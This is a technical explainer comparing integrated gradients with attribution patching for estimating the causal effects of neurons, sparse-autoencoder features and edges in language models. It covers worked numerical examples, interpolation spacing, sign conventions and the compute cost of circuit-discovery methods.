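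$$\text{IE} = \delta^{\top} \int_0^1 \nabla_a m \,\big|_{a = a(t)}\, dt$$

An integral over an interval of length 1 is an average, so the indirect effect equals the activation difference times the average gradient. AtP uses the gradient at t = 0 instead of that average. On the made-up concave curve g(t) = g(0) + 0.8t − 0.4t², the slope falls steadily from 0.8 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 1. The average slope is 0.4, which equals the true increase g(1) − g(0), while AtP would use 0.8.

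The equation is exact if the experimenter moves one node alone and every value that doesn't depend on it stays as it was in the clean run. The only error comes from replacing the integral with a finite number of points:

$$\text{IG} = \delta^{\top}\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_a m \,\big|_{a = a(t_k)}$$

Each point takes a forward pass with the node set to a(t_k), then a backward pass. The same average works for an edge if the experimenter changes the sender's output only where it enters the receiver. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) write out the average for edges in *SAGE*.

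With enough points, averaging removes both causes of missed nodes that Kramár and colleagues identified. If the curve is flat at the clean end, the average still includes gradients from the steep part. If a direct contribution of +1.00 and a later one of −0.90 nearly cancel, their average slopes add up to the true total of 0.10. Cancellation makes the total more sensitive to numerical error, since using too few points might give −0.91 for the second contribution, which would change the total by a tenth.

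The values along the path don't have to be ones the model would produce, because g(1) − g(0) depends only on the endpoints. The average is therefore valid even if the path includes the halfway points between tokens that Nanda distrusted in the first MLP. If the curve between the endpoints is irregular, averaging the gradient accurately takes more points.

For a single node, however, IG has no practical use. Once the activations are stored, patching the node exactly takes one forward pass, while computing ten gradients takes ten forward and ten backward passes, equivalent to about 30 forward passes. IG saves compute only when many nodes share those passes. If they share them by moving between their clean and corrupted values together, the equation no longer guarantees that each node's score is exact.

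### A worked example with a sigmoid

Let the metric be the sigmoid function of a single neuron's value, the same S-shaped curve that an attention weight follows:

$$m = \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}$$

Suppose the neuron's value is 6 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input, so δ is −6. The metric falls from 0.9975 to 0.5, so the indirect effect is −0.4975.

The slope of the sigmoid is σ(a)(1 − σ(a)), which is 0.00247 at a = 6. AtP therefore gives −6 × 0.00247 = −0.0148, about 34 times too small.

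To compute IG with N = 5, divide the path into five equal parts and take the gradient in the middle of each.

| t | a(t) | Slope of m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 0.0045 |
| 0.3 | 4.2 | 0.0146 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.0452 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.1217 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2288 |

The average slope is 0.0829, and multiplying it by −6 gives −0.498, which is within 0.0002 of the true effect before rounding. Over half of the sum comes from the last point, far from the clean value where AtP takes its gradient. More points reduce the error. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) notes that the error with N points shrinks in proportion to 1/N² if they are midpoints, but only 1/N if they are at the ends of the parts.

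### Kinks and jumps in the curve

The derivation requires the metric to be continuous along the path and differentiable almost everywhere, meaning at all points except a set with zero total length. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) stated a similar condition when they introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and said that networks built from sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling operations satisfy it.

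A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so its graph has a kink at zero, where the slope is undefined. Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-variable network with such a kink:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of 1 over the first half of the path, then stays flat over the second half. The average slope is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in x gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, the exact change in f. The kink at x = 1 is a single point, so the slope the software assigns there doesn't affect the integral.

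The condition is not quite enough in general. The Cantor function is continuous and rises from 0 to 1, although its slope is zero almost everywhere. Networks made of finitely many smooth pieces can't produce such a curve.

Jumps do cause errors, because IG averages slopes, and the slopes on either side of a jump don't include the jump itself. Some SAEs have jumps because they use a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. Suppose an SAE keeps only the largest coefficient, and patching an earlier node leaves feature A at 1.0 while raising feature B from 0.6 to 1.4. The SAE drops B until t = 0.5, when the two are equal, and keeps it from then on. If the metric equals B's coefficient after the top-k rule, it stays at 0 for the first half of the path, jumps to 1.0, and then climbs to 1.4. The slope is 0 on the first half and 0.8 on the second, so IG gives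 0.4 instead of 1.4, and adding more points doesn't recover the missing 1.0.

Marks and colleagues also studied Gemma-2-2B, a larger model than Pythia-70M, using publicly available SAEs with a Jump-ReLU. This function returns 0 up to a threshold and the input above it, so a coefficient jumps as it crosses the threshold. The jump matters only if it reaches the metric, and it doesn't here because Marks and colleagues keep the SAE's error term in the calculation. When a coefficient jumps up, the error term changes by the opposite amount, so their sum still equals the model's own activation, which doesn't jump. If the model ran on the SAE's reconstruction without the error term, the jump would reach the metric.

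Models themselves can contain discontinuities. For example, a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to the few sub-networks with the highest scores, so a small change in an activation can switch the token to a different sub-network.

### From inputs to hidden activations

Sundararajan and colleagues developed integrated gradients to attribute a network's prediction to its inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a question. They measure each prediction against a baseline, which might be a black image, or a vector of zeros in place of a word's embedding. For an input x, a baseline x′ and a network F, the score of input feature i is

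$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

If the corrupted input is the baseline, α equals 1 − t, because this path starts at the baseline and ends at the input. The result also has the opposite sign from the indirect effect, because this formula measures what x adds relative to the baseline.

They object to plain gradients because of saturation. They argue that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and the predictions differ, that feature should get a nonzero score, a requirement they call sensitivity. In the one-variable network above, with x = 2 as the input and x = 0 as the baseline, the gradient at the input is 0, so plain gradients give x a score of zero even though changing x raised the output from 0 to 1. IG avoids this failure because a function that meets the continuity condition can't change if its slope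 is zero all along the path. Hanna and colleagues point out that AtP has essentially the same formula as an older input-attribution method, gradient times input with a baseline, and therefore the same problem with zero gradients.

Integrated gradients also satisfy a stronger property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The scores add up to the total change in the output. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), which extends the method to internal neurons, explains that we can therefore interpret each score as a contribution to that change.

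When the experimenter moves only one hidden node, completeness means that the scores of that node's coordinates, such as those of a head's output, add up to the node's indirect effect. A neuron or SAE feature has only one coordinate, so its score equals its indirect effect. Completeness does not imply that the scores of different nodes add up to the difference between the clean and corrupted runs.

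*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) defines F(t₁, …, t_N) as the metric on the clean prompt after each of N components has shifted by a fraction tᵢ of its activation difference. The exact effect of one component is the change in F when its fraction goes from 0 to 1 and the others stay at 0. Completeness across components applies to a different path, on which all the fractions rise from 0 to 1 together.

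An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how much the path can matter. Their function is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two variables, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). In attribution patching, x₁ and x₂ could be two neurons in the same layer, with clean values (1, 3) and corrupted values (0, 0). If the metric is min(x₁, x₂), it falls from 1 to 0 when both neurons change from clean to corrupted.

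| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one neuron at a time | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| IG, one neuron at a time | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| AtP | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| IG, both neurons together | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Shapley–Shubik | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

Setting either neuron to 0 lowers the minimum to 0, so exact patching gives each neuron −1. IG gives the same result when it moves one neuron at a time. For x₂, the slope is 0 as the value falls from 3 to 1, then 1 as it falls from 1 to 0, so the average slope is one third, and multiplying by −3 gives −1. AtP gives x₂ an attribution of 0 because the slope is 0 at the clean value. If both neurons move together, x₁ is always the smaller, so IG attributes the whole effect to x₁.

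Shapley–Shubik is a cost-sharing rule from economics. It switches the neurons one at a time, credits each with the change its switch produces, and averages these credits over all possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between Shapley–Shubik and IG somewhat subjective. The choice is easier for someone estimating indirect effects, because only the methods in the first two rows give them.

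### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues defended their method with axioms because they found no experiment that could separate a faulty attribution method from a faulty model or from the effects of unnatural inputs. Besides sensitivity and completeness, they list three requirements:

- A variable that the function ignores gets a score of zero.
- Scores are linear, so a weighted sum of two networks gets the same weighted sum of their scores.
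- Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however their designers built them. They call this implementation invariance.

They cite Friedman's theorem that only methods that integrate gradients along paths satisfy these three and completeness. They then prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to variables with identical roles and values. Averaging over several paths, as Shapley–Shubik does, can also achieve this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that the method still depends on assumptions despite such results, because each result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

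Little of this matters when one node is moved alone, because exact patching gives the right answer and a researcher can test an estimate against it. The path between the clean and corrupted values doesn't have to be straight either. If the metric is smooth, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives the same total effect for every smooth path between them. A different path would change only how that total is divided among the coordinates of a head's output. The choice of path becomes important when several nodes move together, because one total must then be divided among them.

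A method can violate an axiom and still be accurate. Sundararajan and colleagues show that layer-wise relevance propagation breaks implementation invariance, because it replaces gradients with rules that depend on how the network is built. Relevance patching takes its backward rules from this method, yet it agreed with exact patching far better than AtP did on the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large.

### The formula for sparse-autoencoder features

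Marks and colleagues apply the average to SAE features and error terms. In the notation used here, their formula is

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \frac{1}{N} \left( \sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m \,\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1 - \alpha) a_{\text{corr}}} \right) (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

They use N = 10, with α running from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. α is the weight on the clean value, so t = 1 − α runs from 1 down to 0.1. The factor 1/N turns the sum of ten gradients into an average, and the last factor is δ.

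Suppose a "plural subject" feature has a coefficient of 0 on "The teacher" and 5 on "The teachers". The formula takes the gradient on "The teacher" with the coefficient set to 0.5, 1.0 and so on up to 5.0, averages the ten results and multiplies the average by 5. For an error term, which is a vector, each of the ten points is a weighted average of the two error vectors. A feature with the same coefficient on both inputs gets a score of zero, because δ is zero.

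Marks and colleagues omitted the factor 1/N from the formula in an early version of their paper and included it in the version published at ICLR 2025. The published form is correct, since the theorem uses the average gradient rather than the sum. Taken literally, the earlier formula would make every score ten times too large. The nodes would rank the same, but far more of them would pass a fixed threshold such as the 0.1 that Marks and colleagues use for several circuits.

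Their ten points also include the corrupted end of the path but not the clean end. In the sigmoid example, the curve is steepest at the corrupted end, so these points give an estimate of −0.572, which is further from the true value of −0.4975 than the estimate from the five midpoints.

#### Getting the gradient of a feature

Computing a feature's gradient in software requires care with the error term. This term is the activation minus the SAE's reconstruction, and the model receives the reconstruction plus the error term. If the backward pass differentiates both, a small increase in a feature's coefficient changes the reconstruction and the error term by equal and opposite amounts, so every feature gets a gradient of zero, even where the metric isn't saturated.

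Marks and colleagues prevent this by treating the error term as a constant when they compute the gradient at a feature. That would distort the gradients at earlier layers, so they also copy the gradient at the rebuilt activation vector directly to the original one, bypassing the SAE. The gradient at feature i is then the ordinary gradient at the activation vector x, measured along the feature's direction:

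$$\nabla_{f_i} m = \nabla_x m \cdot v_i$$

If raising x by a small amount along "plural subject" raises m by 0.3 times that amount, the feature's gradient is 0.3.

#### Single inputs and whole datasets

When a task has no natural corrupted input, Marks and colleagues use zero as the corrupted value. The path then runs from the feature's value on the input to zero, so δ is minus that value. The derivation is unchanged, but the score now estimates the effect of removing the feature rather than replacing its value with one from another input.

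For a dataset, they average the signed scores over all pairs and keep the nodes whose average is large in absolute value. Effects of opposite sign can cancel between pairs. Syed and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues avoid this by averaging absolute values. The risk is smaller in the agreement tasks, because m always compares the verb that fits the corrupted input with the one that fits the clean input. A feature that encodes grammatical number should change m in the same direction whether the subject changes to plural or to singular.

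If the sentences follow a template, Marks and colleagues score a feature separately at each token position. Otherwise, they sum its scores across the positions in each input, so the feature appears only once in the circuit.

### The check against exact patching in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact patching on 30 inputs in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, such as "The athlete that the managers like". For each layer, they plotted the estimated effect of each feature and error term at each token position against its exact effect.

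AtP was accurate for most nodes but sometimes underestimated the effect, most clearly in the layer 0 MLP and the early layers of the residual stream. IG was significantly more accurate there, and the experiments used it. Nanda had found AtP unreliable for the same kinds of component in GPT-2 small, using whole activation vectors rather than SAE features. Splitting those vectors into features therefore does not remove the problem.

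The derivation predicts this improvement if the metric is flatter near the clean value than further along the path. The plots can't confirm this explanation because they compare only the final scores and don't show how the metric changes between the clean and corrupted values. Marks and colleagues don't give a correlation or an average error, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The evidence comes from one sentence structure in a six-layer model, and deeper models have more nonlinear steps between an early node and the output.

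## What the interpolation parameter controls

The interpolation parameter t sets the point between the clean and corrupted values at which the gradient is computed. It doesn't scale the activation difference δ. If a neuron has a value of 0.2 on "The teacher" and 1.0 on "The teachers", then t = 0.25 sets it to 0.4. The gradient at 0.4 enters the average, but the formula multiplies that average by the full δ of 0.8, not by the 0.2 that the neuron has moved.

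Multiplying δ by t as well would give the wrong answer even for a linear function. If δ is 0.8 and the slope is 0.5 everywhere, the neuron's effect is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, but multiplying each of ten gradients (at t = 0.1 to 1.0) by tδ and averaging gives 0.22.

AtP is the special case that uses one point, t = 0. In the sigmoid example, where the neuron falls from 6 to 0 and the exact effect is −0.498, a single gradient gives an estimate of −0.015 at t = 0, −0.271 at t = 0.5 and −1.5 at t = 1. By the mean value theorem, the gradient at some point on a smooth curve always gives the exact effect, and here that point is near t = 0.62. This point differs between nodes, however, and finding it requires already knowing the exact effect.

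Sometimes t has a physical meaning. *What Drives Representation Steering?* studies vectors that researchers add to a chat model's activations to make it refuse requests or stop refusing them. The path runs from the activations without the vector to the activations with it, so intermediate values of t correspond to runs with a weaker steering vector.

### Which end of the path the points include

Marks and colleagues include the corrupted endpoint in their interpolation points but not the clean one. Hanna and colleagues do the opposite. Their points lie a fraction k/m of the way from the corrupted value to the clean value, with k running from 1 to m, so the last point is the clean value. Venhoff and colleagues give a nearly identical formula that starts at the clean value, so their last point is the corrupted value.

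Another variant includes both ends. Hanna and Mueller (2024) use it in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, which studies sentences that are ambiguous partway through. Their formula sums the gradients for k = 0 to K, which makes K + 1 gradients, but divides by K. With K = 10, as in the paper, this would make every score 10% too large even if the metric were linear.

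The table applies each spacing to the sigmoid example with five steps. It compares only the spacings, not the full methods, some of which also move more than one node along the path.

| Spacing | Values of t | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −0.349 |
| Marks and colleagues, Venhoff and colleagues | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | −0.646 |
| Hanna and Mueller | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 (sum divided by 5) | −0.649 |
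| Midpoints | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | −0.498 |
| Exact effect | | −0.498 |

If the metric is the KL divergence from the clean output, its slope is zero at the clean end, so one of the m gradients that Hanna and colleagues average contributes nothing. In the earlier example with "is" and "are", the patch produces a divergence of 0.368, which five points with their spacing estimate as 0.283. Five points that include the corrupted end instead of the clean end give 0.459, and five midpoints give 0.367. The underestimate may do little harm to a ranking, because if the divergence grows with the square of t for every node, every score is too small by the same fraction, 1/m, and the order stays the same.

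### Which way the sign points

Suppose corrupting a head in IOI lowers the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" by 2. With that difference as the metric, the indirect effect is −2. Hanna and colleagues would give the head +2 because they negate the metric to get a loss and estimate the change in the loss. Marks and colleagues would also give it +2 because they subtract the logit of the clean input's answer from that of the corrupted input's answer. A positive score therefore means that a node supports the clean answer in both papers, although their formulas differ.

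The sign in Hanna and Mueller's formula doesn't match the sign in their results. Their metric is the probability of a continuation that fits the first reading, such as a full stop, minus the probability of "was". They define a feature's effect as the change in this metric when the feature is set to zero, so a feature that promotes the first reading has a negative effect. Their results follow this definition, but their formula multiplies the gradient by the feature's value minus zero, instead of zero minus its value, which gives the same feature a positive score. This doesn't change a ranking by absolute size, but anyone who reimplements the formula and sorts features by the reading they support would swap the two groups.

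### Endpoints, midpoints and the size of the error

The errors in the table follow a simple rule. If the points include only one end of the path, the error is approximately

$$\pm \frac{g'(1) - g'(0)}{2N}$$

with a plus sign if they include the corrupted end and a minus sign if they include the clean end. In the sigmoid example, the slope with respect to t is −0.015 at the clean end and −1.5 at the corrupted end. With N = 5, the rule predicts errors of about 0.149 in either direction, which is what the table contains.

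By the same rule, the leading error is zero when the curve is equally steep at both ends, for example when it is flat, rises, and flattens again. It then hardly matters which end the points include, as long as there are enough points to capture the rise.

Midpoints are more accurate because the errors within each part nearly cancel. If the slope is increasing, the slope in the middle of a part is too high for the first half and too low for the second half by about the same amount, so the midpoint error shrinks in proportion to 1/N² rather than 1/N. Averaging the two endpoint estimates also works well and gives −0.497 for the sigmoid, but it takes six gradients rather than five.

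*What Drives Representation Steering?* uses midpoints with ten steps, since they require no extra compute. The formula in its main text still uses endpoint spacing, and the midpoint version appears only in an appendix.

### How many points are enough

Hanna and colleagues use five points. They tried 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50 on IOI, Greater-Than and a gender-bias task, in which GPT-2 small continues sentences such as "The nurse said that" with "she" or "he". For each setting they scored the edges, selected a circuit (a subset of edges that should suffice for the task) and measured its faithfulness, meaning how well the model still did the task with every other edge corrupted. Two points gave an unfaithful circuit on Greater-Than. With three or more, faithfulness was high and changed little, so they chose five to leave a margin.

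Five points is far fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended for an error within 5%. Hanna and colleagues offer two explanations: finding a faithful circuit may not require accurate scores, and matched prompts may produce activations much closer together than a photograph and a black image. Their results support the first explanation, since their scores did not approximate the exact effects accurately even where the circuits were faithful. Their test therefore justifies using five points to select edges, but not to measure effects. On the sigmoid, their spacing gives −0.250 with three points and −0.349 with five, so a score can change by 40% between two settings that the faithfulness test wouldn't distinguish.

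They also tried averaging only the gradients on the clean and corrupted runs, with no points in between. This did about as well as five points on every task except subject-verb agreement, and better than their own method with two points. Venhoff and colleagues adopted it because it takes less compute. The average can still be badly wrong for an individual node. For the sigmoid, averaging the slopes at the two ends gives −0.757.

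A later test suggests that three points can be too few. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) computes attribution scores with seven steps and reports a difference in how similar those scores are. Rerunning the analysis with fewer steps gave these results:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

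With three steps, the difference would have been less than half as large as with seven. The loss is the KL divergence between a model with an adapter (a small set of added weights) at full strength and the same model with the adapter scaled down. Its slope is therefore zero at full strength, which may partly explain the smaller difference with three steps. The difference is still falling slowly from four steps to seven, where the test stops, so the test doesn't establish where the value settles.

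#### Sharp changes

The number of points needed depends on how abruptly the slope changes, rather than on the length of the path alone. Suppose that patching a key raises an attention score from −30 to +30 relative to the other scores. The attention weight goes from almost 0 to almost 1, and about 90% of that rise happens between −3 and +3, a tenth of the path. Midpoints give the following estimates of the increase in the weight:

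| Midpoints | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.96 |
| 40 | 1.00 |

With five points, one lands in the middle of the steep stretch and its gradient counts for a fifth of the path, so the estimate is three times too large. With ten points, the nearest ones fall on either side of the steepest part, so the estimate is too small. The estimate becomes accurate once several points fall inside the steep stretch.

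A researcher who doesn't know the shape of the curve can keep adding points until the estimate stops changing. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for SAE features in eight language models, starting with 16 midpoints and doubling to at most 128. The paper notes that this check can miss errors, because it tests whether the sum of the signed scores has stopped changing, but the reported measure is the sum of their absolute values. Positive and negative errors can cancel in the first sum while remaining in the second.

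Repeating an analysis on new data doesn't test whether the integral approximation uses enough terms. *SCALAR* (2025), which scores connections between SAE features in toy language models, approximates each integral with five terms. It finds virtually identical scores with a different random sample of activations, which shows that the sample is large enough. But both runs used five terms, so they would share any error caused by having too few.

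### What the other end of the path means

The value at t = 1 determines what the score measures. With a value from a matched input, the score measures a contrast: how much the output depends on the node's response to the detail that differs. With zero, it measures removal: how much the output would change without the node. The two can select different features. In this made-up example, "The teacher" is the clean input:

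| Feature | "The teacher" | "The teachers" | δ with corrupted value | δ with zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Plural subject | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Noun | 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

Setting the singular feature to zero gives the same result as setting it to its corrupted value. The plural feature is inactive on the clean input, so only setting it to its corrupted value can reveal its effect. The noun feature may be necessary for the model to predict a verb at all, but it has the same value on both inputs, so its effect shows up only when it is set to zero. More accurate integration can't make the two measurements agree, because the exact effects differ.

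Marks and colleagues use a zero baseline when they have only single inputs. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) does the same with Gemma-2-2B, adapting code that expects pairs of prompts. Hanna and Mueller use a zero baseline throughout, although they also wrote unambiguous versions of each sentence, replacing "knew" with "wrote" or "said", and could have paired these with the originals. Contrasting "knew" with "said" would measure the effect of changing the verb. They wanted to know which features support each reading of the ambiguous sentence, including features that the unambiguous version might share. A zero baseline suits that question better because it estimates the effect of removing a feature.

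Zero is a more sensible value for some kinds of node than for others. Hanna and colleagues warn that it may lie outside the range of a component's normal activations, so zeroing even an unimportant component can break the model. Hanna and Mueller argue that SAE features are an exception, because training pushes a feature's coefficient to zero unless the activation differs from its average in some respect. Zero is therefore a feature's default value, but it has no such meaning for a neuron. This argument is convincing for rarely active features, but less so for features that are active on most inputs, for which zero is unusual.

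For coarse components, a common compromise is the node's average over a dataset. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) uses this average as the far end of the path and moves one component at a time. The score then estimates the effect of replacing the component's input-specific output with its typical output. AtP predicted these effects poorly: across five training seeds, its correlation with the exact effects was −0.218, −0.194, −0.632, 0.110 and 0.585. The paper attributes this to the loss being close to a minimum after training, where the slope is small and the curvature dominates. It replaced AtP with IG, but when only one component moves at a time, IG is guaranteed to match the exact effect apart from numerical error, so the match doesn't count as a successful prediction.

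### Values that the model never produces

Nanda's doubt about points halfway between two tokens suggests a general objection to IG, that it uses gradients at values that may never occur when the model runs normally.

The objection does not apply to the exact integral with one node, because that integral depends only on the metric's values at the two endpoints. If the metric rises by 10 at a blended value and falls back as the node moves toward the second endpoint, the rise and the fall cancel.

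The objection matters in practice when only a few points are used. If that rise takes up a tenth of the path, the slope there is 100. If one of five points lands on the rise, it adds 20 to the estimate, and nothing cancels this if no point lands on the fall. Using more points fixes the problem, so it concerns numerical accuracy rather than what the score means.

The objection is stronger when several nodes move together, because the gradients at the blended values then determine how much of the total each node gets, as in the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂). If the model behaves strangely at those values, the shares are affected, and adding points makes them more precise without removing that effect.

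AtP avoids the objection about unnatural intermediate values because it takes its gradient on an ordinary run, yet it can be far less accurate. Natural intermediate values are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good estimate. If the endpoint is unnatural, the objection applies to the exact effect as well as the estimate. For example, setting a head's output to zero may put the model in a state that no input produces.

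### A path that follows the gradient

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, object to the straight path for another reason. They examined an edge in GPT-2 small on IOI and found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. They argue that averaging over these flat stretches makes edge scores unreliable, and propose a path that avoids them.

Flat stretches correctly contribute almost nothing to the integral, because the metric barely changes there. But if two of five gradients fall on flat stretches, only three remain to capture the rest of the curve. Adding points or placing them better would fix this on the straight path.

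EAP-GP instead builds its path one step at a time. Starting at the clean activation, it takes k steps of length 1, each in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared distance between the model's current output and its output with the corrupted activation. It then averages the gradients of the metric at the points along the path and multiplies the average by the full difference between the clean and corrupted activations.

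This procedure loses the guarantee that made IG exact. On a curved path, the fundamental theorem of calculus requires multiplying each gradient by the step taken at that point, not by the overall difference. Suppose a node with two coordinates goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the metric is the square of the second coordinate, so the exact effect is 1. If the path raises the first coordinate and then the second, the gradient is zero on the first leg, and its second component averages 1 on the second leg. Multiplying each gradient by its own step gives 1, but multiplying the average gradient over the whole path by the overall difference gives 0.5.

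Steps of fixed length also may not end at the corrupted value. In the sigmoid example, five steps take the neuron from 6 to 1 rather than to 0, and the estimate is −0.445, which is less accurate than the estimate from five midpoints on the straight path. A neuron that starts at 5.5 would eventually jump back and forth between 0.5 and −0.5. Zhang and colleagues report that faithfulness sometimes declined with more than five steps. They suggest that the path oscillates near the corrupted activation, where the gradients become small and their directions unstable.

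Even so, the circuits improved. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits that keep 2.5% of the edges in GPT-2 small, along with the computation time on one GPU. The two methods that average gradients use five steps.

| Method | IOI faithfulness | IOI time | Greater-Than faithfulness | Greater-Than time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG, straight path | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
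| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

Zhang and colleagues report their largest gain, 17.7 percentage points, on IOI. On Greater-Than and gender bias, all three methods scored similarly, and EAP-GP improved on EAP-IG by only about 2 points. EAP-GP takes almost five times as long as EAP-IG because constructing each point requires a forward and a backward pass in addition to those that compute the score.

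Using more points on the straight path probably wouldn't close the gap on IOI, since Hanna and colleagues found that faithfulness changed little between 3 and 50 steps. The new path must therefore change which edges rank highly. These tests don't establish whether it ranks them more accurately, because they measure how well the selected edges work together, not how close each score is to the edge's exact effect.

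## Interpolating one layer's features or the whole input

Several methods are called integrated gradients, but only moving one node at a time gives an estimate of the indirect effect that matches exact patching with enough steps. That takes more compute than patching the node, so published methods move many nodes in the same run. Marks and colleagues move all the sparse-autoencoder features of a layer together. Hanna and colleagues blend the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, run the model on the blend and collect gradients from every part of the model, which they call edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG).

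The procedures also need very different amounts of compute. The table shows the number of runs each one needs for GPT-2 small with N = 5, where a run is one forward pass and one backward pass. The nodes are the token embeddings, the 144 attention heads and the 12 MLPs. They form 25 sublayers, because the heads in each layer work in parallel and so share a sublayer.

| What moves in each run | Number of runs | What a score estimates |
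|---|---|---|
| One node | 5 × 157 = 785 | The node's indirect effect |
| All nodes in one sublayer | 5 × 25 = 125 | The node's share of the effect of patching the whole sublayer |
| The token embeddings | 5 | No single patching experiment |

If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, 125 runs take as much compute as about 375 forward passes, while patching all 157 nodes exactly takes only 157. Interpolating one sublayer at a time is therefore a poor way to score heads and MLPs, and it saves compute only when each sublayer contains many more nodes.

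SAE features are numerous enough that integrated gradients takes much less compute than patching each feature exactly. Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs on Pythia-70M: one for the embeddings, and one each for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of its six layers. The averages they report add up to about 1,860 active features per token. In "The athlete that the managers like", changing "athlete" to "athletes" can affect five token positions, so exact patching would take roughly 9,000 to 19,000 forward passes, depending on how many features are active on both inputs. Integrated gradients with ten steps for each of the 19 SAEs takes 190 runs, each with a forward and a backward pass, which is equivalent to 570 forward passes.

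This procedure takes more runs for deeper models. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and 78 SAEs of the same three types, so ten steps for each SAE take 780 runs. EAP-IG takes N runs for a model of any depth.

### Sharing one effect among the features of a layer

The formula from Marks and colleagues describes moving a single node, but their estimate of the compute required implies that nodes move together. They put the extra compute at N times the model's serial depth, which is the number of stages that must run one after another, and say that any number of nodes can share a run if none depends on another. Sharing a run means setting all of those nodes to their blended values at once. Hanna and colleagues describe the procedure the same way, with N passes for each sublayer in turn.

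Nodes in different layers need separate runs, because fixing a later node's value blocks the influence of the earlier nodes that feed it. For example, fixing the residual stream after layer 3 at every position would prevent layers 0 to 2 from affecting the output, so every gradient there would be zero.

Features in the same layer don't block each other, but they can still interact further on. Suppose the metric is the product of two features:

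$$m = f_1 f_2$$

Both features are 0 on the clean input and 1 on the corrupted input. Patching $f_1$ alone gives 1 × 0 = 0, so its indirect effect is 0, and the same holds for $f_2$. If both features instead move together from 0 to 1, so that each equals $t$, the slope of $m$ with respect to $f_1$ is $f_2 = t$, which averages 1/2 over the path. Multiplying by the activation difference of 1 gives each feature a score of 1/2. The two scores add up to 1, the effect of patching both features at once.

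The joint path splits the pair's combined effect between the two features. Using more steps makes the estimate of 1/2 more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 0. The joint path can also understate a feature's effect. If both features are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input, patching either one lowers m by 1, but the joint path gives each a score of −1/2.

For a product of two features, the joint score for $f_1$ is the average of the exact effects of patching it with $f_2$ clean and with $f_2$ corrupted, which here are 0 and 1. This rule doesn't hold in general. If the metric is $f_1^2 f_2$, the joint path gives $f_1$ a score of 2/3 and $f_2$ a score of 1/3, although patching either one alone on the clean run still has no effect.

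Someone searching for a circuit may want the joint scores, because patching one feature at a time on the clean run would miss both halves of an AND gate, but someone who wants to predict the result of patching $f_1$ needs the answer 0. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the joint estimates from Marks and colleagues were closer than AtP's to the one-at-a-time effects, so interactions probably caused less error there than the curvature that AtP ignores. This may not hold for other models or tasks.

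Joint movement preserves completeness within a sublayer. With enough steps, the scores of all the sublayer's nodes, summed over all token positions, equal the effect of replacing its whole output with the corrupted value. For the residual stream, this replacement turns the rest of the calculation into the corrupted run. If m is −3 on "The teacher" and +3 on "The teachers", the scores in each residual layer therefore add up to 6. In a six-layer model the residual scores would total 36, so summing across layers counts the same information six times.

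### Blending the token embeddings

EAP-IG interpolates only the model's input. The interpolated input e(t) consists of token embeddings a fraction t of the way from the clean prompt to the corrupted one. At t = 0.2 on the teacher pair, the vector at the second position is 80% "teacher" and 20% "teachers", which is not the embedding of any token. The researcher runs the model on e(t) without altering any later activations and records the gradient at the input of each node.

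For an edge from node u to node v, the score is

$$\text{EAP-IG}(u, v) = (z_{u,\text{corr}} - z_{u,\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_v L(e(t_k))$$

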